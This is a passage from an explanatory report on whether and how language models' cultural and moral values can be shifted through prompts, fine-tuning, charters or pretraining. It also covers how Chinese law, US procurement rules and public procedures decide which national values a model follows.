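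Differences between companies are the other main reason. With two models per country, as in the debate study, the choice of models can easily decide the result. If Negru and colleagues had compared only Llama and DeepSeek, they would have found similar scores on most dimensions, whereas comparing only Llama and Qwen would have shown very different scores. Studies with more models, such as those by Haslett and colleagues and by Didenko and colleagues, find little or no effect of country of origin. Their results deserve more weight, at least on everyday and private matters.

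On this evidence, the advice a country's citizens get about marriage or parents would probably not change much if the country replaced an American assistant with a Chinese one. The choice probably matters more for questions about governments and history, where Chinese developers have rules to follow and state-scripted news can affect a model's answers.

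## How far a model's values can be changed on purpose

A government that dislikes the values of every model on the market can try to change one. The cheapest method is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the most expensive is to pretrain a new model. A method's price doesn't reliably indicate what it achieves, partly because researchers have tested the cheap methods far more than the expensive ones.

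### Naming a country in the prompt

Any company that builds a service on a foreign model can add an instruction at almost no cost. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models, covering thirteen countries and seven languages. Each model first answered in English with no country named. It then answered in a language that survey interviewers had used in a given country, such as French in Canada, with the country mentioned in one of three ways or not at all.

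The researchers measured the gap between each answer and the spread of answers in the country's survey, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gaps started between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each version narrowed them, with a minus sign where they widened.

| Model | Local language only | User says "I am from" the country | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts the answer of someone from the country |
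|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | -0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | -0.034 | -0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The gap could never have closed completely, because each model gave one answer per question and version. If half of Kenyans say yes and half say no, either answer leaves a gap of 0.5. Even so, predicting narrowed the gap by only about a fifth at best. When the user only mentioned a country, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 on average but ended up just 0.007 closer to that country's.

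The version that worked best is the least relevant to advice, because a model can correctly predict that most Jordanians consider God very important without giving religion any more weight when it advises a Jordanian. A user who writes "I am from India" is using the second version, which narrowed the gap by about a tenth at most.

Answers about religion moved closest to the survey, and those about gender roles and the importance of work also improved in some models. Answers about trust in institutions and about democracy hardly improved. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic.

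Wedgwood and colleagues did not measure whether the answers became stereotyped, though they cite earlier work in which naming a country led a model to give stereotyped justifications. Some of their results suggest that the models relied on a general impression of each country. The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan and Egypt, which differ from the English-speaking world in several ways at once. For Britain, Canada and the United States, Qwen's predictions were further from the survey results than its original answers were. A general impression of Jordan as a religious country is enough to improve an answer about God, but it is little help in predicting how Jordanians view their courts.

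Some values may not change in response to prompts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* tried to identify the least intensive method that would shift each of ten basic values in two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. Of the 20 cases, 12 needed only a prompt, two needed step-by-step reasoning, and five needed further training. In the remaining case, tradition in the Qwen model, no method the researchers tried shifted the value enough, so they assigned it to pretraining.

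When the researchers repeated the test with different data, a prompt worked again in all 12 cases where it had worked before, and also in four of the five that had seemed to need training. A developer who relied on the first results would therefore have paid for unnecessary training in those four cases. Tradition was the only value that needed more than a prompt in both models and both tests. That result doesn't necessarily apply to filial duty, because the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten values the study uses, counts honouring one's parents under conformity. A prompt was enough to shift conformity in both models.

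### Fine-tuning on survey answers

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trained models on survey answers and then tested them on a subject the training had left out. They divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They asked each model 100 times per group to answer as a member of that group and rate how important God is in their life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then trained two of the models on the most common answers to non-religious questions from the five groups each model had matched worst.

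LoRA trains a small set of additional weights without changing a model's original ones. Training the Polish model Bielik this way took 1,180 examples and less than 14 minutes on one advanced chip. At about $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost less than 50 cents.

Bielik's distance from its five target groups, all American, fell by 16.8% on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that it had learned something general about how such Americans answer. But Bielik also began to give higher numbers for other groups, which brought it closer to most Slovak groups, who are also fairly religious, and took it further from 20 of the 23 Chinese ones. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B, trained on the answers of largely secular Chinese groups, also began to give higher numbers, and its distance from its own targets grew by 13.9%. Training on American and Chinese answers moved the two models in the same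 direction, so it may have taught them to choose higher numbers and little about either country.

A model can also misjudge groups within a single country, which might concern a ministry in Warsaw more than its model misjudging elderly Chinese people. After training, Bielik's answers were closer to those of six of the 12 American groups it was not trained on, and further from those of the other six.

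The content of the training examples seems to matter more than their language. In an experiment by Jinnai that Czolgowski and Iyasele review, a model trained on Japanese moral norms written in English outperformed one trained on Western norms written in Japanese. Translated foreign examples are therefore a poor substitute for local ones.

### Fine-tuning on Sri Lankan situations

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) trained models on everyday situations instead of survey answers. They surveyed 205 volunteers in Sri Lanka and kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed, such as hospitality, modesty and patriotism. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini then turned Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 examples, each with a situation, a value and a short explanation of how they are connected. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. The researchers trained three models on most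 of these examples, plus 50,000 general ones in Sinhala.

The test deliberately differed from the training. For each of 1,000 items, in English and Sinhala, a model had to decide which of two statements was justifiable, or choose both or neither. Some replies were invalid because they gave none of the permitted answers. The last column leaves these out, on the assumption that the researchers had counted them as wrong.

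| Model and method | Correct, before and after | Invalid, before and after | Correct among valid answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights trained | 61.0%, 86.3% | 18.2%, 0% | 75%, 86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 61.0%, 79.0% | 18.2%, 0.7% | 75%, 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 64.5%, 73.6% | 13.8%, 1.2% | 75%, 74% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 73.4%, 56.9% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 73%, 57% |

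More than half of the smaller Qwen model's best gain, and all of the larger one's, came from learning to answer in the right format. The general Sinhala examples may account for some of the rest of the smaller model's gain. Muthugala and colleagues report results only for training that combined these examples with the ones on Sri Lankan values, so nobody can tell how much the values examples contributed. In Sinhala, the smaller model's score rose from 49% to as much as 84%, which is valuable but could largely reflect better Sinhala.

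Aya got worse at the test even though it had learned its training task well. It wrote the best English explanations of any of the trained models for new situations like those in its training, but this skill did not carry over to choosing between statements. Testing it only on familiar tasks would have made the project look successful.

Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% with no Sri Lankan training, higher than any of the trained models. Either Gemma already shares these values or, more likely, many of the questions have answers that people almost anywhere would accept. Determination and generosity are Sri Lankan values, but Californians value them too. A test of imported values needs questions on which Sri Lankans and the model's makers would disagree.

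### Tuning for Portugal

The clearest comparison of a tuned model with its original concerns knowledge. For *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) wrote 327 questions that people raised in Portugal should be able to answer, such as who the first king was. The questions do not name the country, so a model has to assume the right one. Portuguese researchers made one of the tested models, Gervásio, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. In the 70-billion-weight versions, Gervásio answered 39.8% of the questions correctly and the original Llama 25.7%. In the 8-billion-weight versions, Gervásio scored 11.3% and Llama 9.8%.

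Then the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. Llama's score rose to 63.3%, slightly above the fine-tuned Gervásio's 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 35.8% to 77.7%. Llama could evidently answer many of the questions already but did not by default treat a question in Portuguese as coming from Portugal. This is also a default, though a factual one, and fine-tuning changed it for people who never mention where they live. A company that serves only Portugal could make the same change with a hidden instruction.

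Fine-tuning can start from a foreign base model, as it did for Gervásio, which was built on an American one. It requires either the model's weights or a supplier that offers training as a service.

### Changing the written principles

Switzerland's Apertus shows how a developer can build a national document into training. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes the Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles draw on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and respect for cultural diversity. Only 226 of the 4.2 million fine-tuning examples were questions and answers about the charter. The charter had a larger role in preference training. The developers separated out about 73,000 controversial prompts, for which a good answer depends on a person's ideology. They gave the charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used it to rate possible answers from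 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. They then trained Apertus towards the higher-rated answers.

The same Qwen model also classified prompts as controversial or uncontroversial, and its labels matched the judgement of human volunteers only 73% of the time. For the uncontroversial prompts, the answers were scored by a ready-made reward model built on Llama, the model family that leaned towards individual achievement in the study by Christian and colleagues. If Qwen had labelled a question about ageing parents uncontroversial, the charter would not have been used to score the answers.

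The charter might not settle that kind of question anyway. One article protects autonomy and another supports fair group decisions. Under a third, the model should handle conflicts between values openly. An assistant could follow all three and still begin its advice with either the job or the parents.

The developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article of the charter. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed. This is good evidence that the charter is acceptable in Switzerland, but weak evidence that it is distinctively Swiss, because nobody asked people elsewhere the same questions. Few people anywhere would object to the article on preventing harm, for example.

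The main evaluations do not show whether the charter changed the model's values. They cover seven areas, including coding, reasoning and cultural knowledge, but do not compare Apertus with a version trained without the charter. Such a comparison could use Swiss referendums, which present concrete choices with real trade-offs. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) recommends them because a model's stated leaning on abstract questions may not predict its choice on an actual policy.

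Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Huang and colleagues in which training a model on publicly sourced principles reduced its social biases on a standard test and barely changed its general knowledge. But most people would want less bias, so the result does not show that written principles can make a model take one side of a real disagreement between countries.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document for Denmark that would record such disagreements, with the minority's wording beside the majority's. On a disputed point, a model could present both positions, follow the majority by default or refer the matter to a person. The researchers simulated the drafting process but assumed that developers can make a model follow the resulting document. A government could try to do so with any open-weight model if it controlled the preference training.

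### Pretraining on local text

Pretraining has the least evidence behind it. None of the pretraining experiments described earlier tested advice about family life. *Do LLMs Have Values?* assigned the value of tradition to pretraining because methods that use less compute had failed, but it reported no successful pretraining run.

Comparisons of finished models cannot show which part of training shaped their values. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, found that European models tended to express comparatively strong support for values such as freedom and equality. *MÖVE* suggests that training data, pretraining methods or later tuning could explain this, but finished models differ in all three. It also notes that the models may just write positively about whatever they are asked.

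A better experiment would start with two copies of one open base model. Researchers would continue pretraining one copy on, say, Nigerian text and the other on the same amount of text from elsewhere, then fine-tune both on the same examples and compare their advice. At the scale of Singapore's SEA-LION, the computing might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Until someone runs this experiment, there is no good evidence that a country has to pretrain its own model to get different values.

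### Local versions from foreign developers

A country can also ask a foreign developer to adapt its product. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced its OpenAI for Countries programme, with ten national or regional projects planned for the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that a big open question was how far the company would be willing to customise ChatGPT.

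OpenAI described how far ChatGPT can be localised in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). A local version can speak with a local accent, follow local law and, as in a pilot for students in Estonia, use the national curriculum. Localisation may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The company also rules out any customer's use of its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation. OpenAI has separately promised never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through hidden instructions.

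These are sensible limits on what a government can demand. If a ministry wanted ChatGPT to deny a massacre, OpenAI's rules would forbid it because that would change a fact. The rules are much less clear about advice. OpenAI writes that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values", but it expressly allows localisation to change only language and tone. Whether an eldest child should stay with ageing parents is not a question of fact, so the rule on facts does not settle whether an Indian version could treat staying as the normal choice.

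OpenAI decides such cases because it writes the document that sets out how its models should behave. It says it takes account of what its staff hear from people around the world, but governments have no vote. They can negotiate or choose another supplier.

Changing ChatGPT's language and tone is closer to dubbing an American serial than to rewriting it for local audiences. Foreign media companies often went further when they made local editions. Star's Hindi channel and the Mexican *Cosmopolitan*, for example, offered content that suited local values. They had a commercial reason to adapt, since their audiences could easily see what was on offer and choose something else. ChatGPT's users may never notice a default, so they are less likely to demand a different one.

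OpenAI's promises about objectivity and localisation apply to products it offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT. An Indian company that builds its own service on an OpenAI model probably has more freedom and could write its own instruction about family duty. If OpenAI objected, the company could fine-tune an open-weight model instead, so it would not need an Indian base model in either case.

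## Who decides what a nation's values are

Anyone who deliberately changes a model's values, whether a ministry or a start-up in Bengaluru, first has to choose the new values. Supporters of the New World Information and Communication Order faced a similar choice in the 1970s. Some shared the Western fear that governments would use the order to justify censorship.

### Critics inside the movement

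Cong describes three of them. Luis Ramiro Beltrán, a Bolivian communication specialist, called the existing system "vertical communication", in which messages come from the top and nobody can answer. He meant that foreign powers dominated Latin America, but also that its own elites dominated the majority. On this view, replacing an American broadcaster with a national one changes who is at the top but may leave the viewer no better off.

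Herbert Schiller held that a movement to free culture should oppose repressive authority, whether foreign or domestic. He distrusted privileged supporters in poor countries who might use a popular anti-colonial campaign to restore their own power.

George Verghese made domestic freedom a condition of international balance, writing that a new order would rest on firm foundations only if countries laid them "at home" at the same time. He wanted national policies to involve the public, especially in rural areas, and to draw on traditional media and many languages. His condition is the most useful of the three because it can be checked, and India itself did not meet it under emergency rule.

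Most advocates replied that a communication policy need not control content. A ministry can pay for transmitters, or for a collection of Telugu text, without telling anyone what to say. But Cong finds that the movement mostly neglected the question of how to stop a government that wanted to censor. The list in Resolution 4/19 ended with the right of the public, ethnic and social groups, and individuals to take an active part in communication, but the resolution set out no procedure for this.

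Cong cites the political theorist Partha Chatterjee, who argued that the national culture a new state identified as its own was often a myth. The myth gave former colonies dignity, but somebody had to decide which customs it included.

### Socialist values in Chinese law

China's central government has decided by law which values AI services must follow. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, patriotism, freedom and friendship. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model (for example by further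 training) and report the case. Regulators can suspend a service or have a foreign one blocked.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, gives engineers the tests that a list of twelve words does not provide. Developers may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of the 31 listed risks.

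Eight of those risks count as violations of socialist values: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, false information, and anything else the law forbids. The standard thus defines the values by what a model must not produce. Apart from pornography, nothing on the list concerns how people should live, so an assistant could tell the eldest child to go abroad or to stay and pass either way. This may help explain why Haslett and colleagues found so little trace of official values in Chinese models' answers about divorce and sex. The part of the standard closest to everyday opinion is a requirement to bring answers nearer to "mainstream perception", a phrase it does not define and which a regulator could perhaps interpret to include a duty to parents.

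The standard requires developers to write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoided every sensitive subject would fail.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the official filing process, so a provider that ignored it would be taking a risk. CSET, which translated it, doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among its drafters, along with universities and state bodies, so the companies helped write the tests that their own models must pass.

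Most evidence of enforcement concerns matters other than national values. In September 2026 China's internet regulator announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted fake news, vulgar or violent material, impersonation and harm to minors. The regulator also said that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot now had stricter review of their training data and answers, but it did not say which answers had changed.

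The law does not cover a model that a Chinese company offers only to users abroad. But a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for users in Nairobi, so the law may still have some effect on them.

### Neutrality in American contracts

The United States has no such law for the public, but its government sets conditions on the models it buys. President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in July 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies how to apply it. The language models they buy must be truthful and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

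The word "intentionally" limits the memo's reach, because nobody intends a lean towards independence that a model picks up from web text. Few officials would call that lean partisan either, since both American parties would probably find it normal. The exception for visible judgments could also help a company that publishes its model's principles. The memo therefore gives little protection against the kind of default that worries critics abroad, though it was never meant to.

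Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for bias test results, the model's hidden instructions, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. A seller that breaks the terms and refuses to correct the problem can lose the contract.

| | China | United States |
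|---|---|---|
| Models covered | services for the public in mainland China | language models that federal agencies buy |
| Required values | core socialist values | truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| Main evidence | the provider's tests, official inspections | documents from the seller |
| Penalty | correction orders, suspension, blocking | loss of the contract |
| Duration | since August 2023, with no end date | December 2025 to December 2027, unless extended |

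The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The Department of Energy (2026) added the principles to its purchasing rules in May, and the Pentagon sent guidance to its buyers in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted standard contract terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the terms on 1 October 2026, before formal rulemaking, with some of the requested changes (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). They took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific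 acquisition rules*).

The American privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other civil society organisations had asked the agency to drop the neutrality provision. The draft did not explain how a developer should measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", yet it let the government judge compliance with its own benchmarks. A company that failed could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. The groups feared that developers would adjust their models to suit whichever administration was in office.

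If nobody can define neutrality, the official who applies the word decides what it means, as with "balanced" news in the 1970s. The American rule is much narrower than the Chinese one, because a company can refuse the contract and still sell to everyone else. But a company that wants federal business may find it cheaper to change one model for all its customers than to maintain two.

### What a national average hides

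A government could try to avoid choosing values by taking them from a survey, but it would still have to decide how to combine people's answers. In Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the measure of how close a model is to a person on one question is

$$A = 1-\frac{|a_p-a_m|}{R}$$

where *a*ₚ is the person's answer, *a*ₘ the model's, and *R* the number of options. Suppose that 60% of a country strongly agree that an eldest child should stay with ageing parents (option 1 of 5) and 40% strongly disagree (option 5). The national average is 2.6. A model that gives the nearest whole answer, 3, scores 0.6 with everybody and agrees with nobody. A model that answers 1 scores 1 with the majority and 0.2 with the minority, or 0.68 on average. A developer who matches the average answer will therefore build a fence-sitter, while one who maximises the average score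 will build an assistant that sides with the majority. Both could claim to have captured the nation's values.

Wightman and colleagues put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and France's Mistral. For the questions that all ten answered, they compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, a difference in distance of 0.090. The difference was 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims, 0.039 between people who found it easiest and hardest to live on their income, and 0.010 between women and men. In general the models were closer to richer, better-educated and less religious people, but they were also closer to people on farms or in the countryside than to people in cities.

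The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than any between social groups, and it hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of people. But country accounted for only 7% to 28% of the variation in how close individuals were to a model, depending on the model. The rest was between people in the same country. Fifteen social factors together accounted for about as much as country did. On the 21 questions about basic values, such as tradition and self-direction, country accounted for much less than the social factors did for six of the ten models.

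These percentages measure how far people are from a model, not how far they are from each other. Two people can be equally far from a model in opposite directions. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also tended to choose the middle option, so a high score may reflect caution as much as shared opinions. But Yao and colleagues compared people directly and also found that groups within a country differed almost as much as countries did.

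If the models already favour the educated and well-off, a national project could easily do the same. The people who write example answers for a ministry are likely to have degrees and live near it. Schiller's warning about privileged supporters of a popular cause would apply to them even if they meant well.

### Regions of India

Differences between regions raise the same problem. In *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), five people from each of five Indian regions answered 611 questions about everyday customs. The researchers counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, but they all gave the same answer to only 52 of these (39.4%). For example, participants in the north named jewellery as the usual gift for new parents, those in the south named bangles, and those in the east and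 west named clothes.

The researchers then gave eight leading models 79 questions on which the regions differed, without naming a region. A model with no regional bias would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. The models chose central India's answer 25% to 29% of the time and western India's only 13% to 18%. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that this is because Hindi, the main language of the north and centre, dominates Indian web text and film.

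Twenty-five people recruited online cannot represent India, and the rule for agreement was strict, since "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers. The questions also covered customs, not moral values, and did not treat marriage and family as separate subjects. The 39.4% therefore does not measure how far Indians agree about duty to parents. The lean towards the centre and north is more worrying for a national project. An Indian developer that pretrained a model mostly on Hindi text might well strengthen that lean, and a user in Chennai would then receive another region's customs from a domestic supplier, which Beltrán would also have called vertical communication.

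### Procedures for choosing

If neither a ministry nor an average can represent everyone, a country needs some procedure for choosing its values. One option is for the public to deliberate on a charter that developers then use in training. The Swiss consulted residents about the charter for Apertus, though only after writing it. People readily agree on principles but then disagree about cases, and where they disagree, a charter can impose the majority's view on everyone else. Participants could judge actual replies to the eldest child instead of phrases such as "respect for autonomy", and the charter could record where they disagreed, as the proposal for Denmark would. An assistant would still have to respond when the public is divided, but users could at least see that it was taking a side.

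Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, want language communities, not states, to be in charge. They borrow from the principles of ownership, control, access and possession that First Nations in Canada drew up for data about themselves. A community could help decide what a reward model should reward, or it could control the pretraining text, though nobody has yet funded this on the necessary scale. Mukherjee and Mathew think the most promising method is for native speakers and cultural experts to write the principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Written principles also make faults easier to trace. If a model mishandles a caste-based insult, testers can check whether it misinterpreted the word or interpreted it correctly but failed to apply the community's rule.

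Mukherjee and Mathew, who both work in online safety, concede that consultation can be tokenistic, that consensus is hard to reach and that norms change. They want companies to place policy teams in the regions they serve and accept slower launches. They worry most that an authoritarian government could use the same tools to enforce conformity in the name of culture, but reply that a single Western standard creates resentment that such governments exploit. That may be true, but it doesn't stop a government from claiming to speak for the community. A better answer is Verghese's condition that outsiders should trust a community's rules only where its members can criticise them openly. Even then, the elders who speak for a community may not represent an eldest child who wants to leave it, so members should also be free to use a different assistant.

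A developer could instead let users choose among several settings. One might begin with the family's needs, another with the user's plans, and a third might set out both without a recommendation. This avoids a single national answer, but some setting has to apply before the user chooses, and most users would probably never change it. The assistant could address this by asking users to choose the first time such a question comes up. Whoever writes the options would still have power over what users can choose, though less if temples, trade unions and universities could add their own.

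The last possibility is to let each user describe their values in their own words. The American memo already allows for this, since it permits judgments that a user asks for. Critics can fairly object that this procedure is itself individualist. It counts only the eldest child's values, while the extended family believes the decision belongs to all of them. No procedure is neutral in this disagreement. But a user who thinks the family should decide can tell the assistant so, and it can then help the child consult them. A rule that put the family first for everyone would not accommodate a child who disagreed. The parents would have no say in the conversation, just as they would have none if their child asked a friend.
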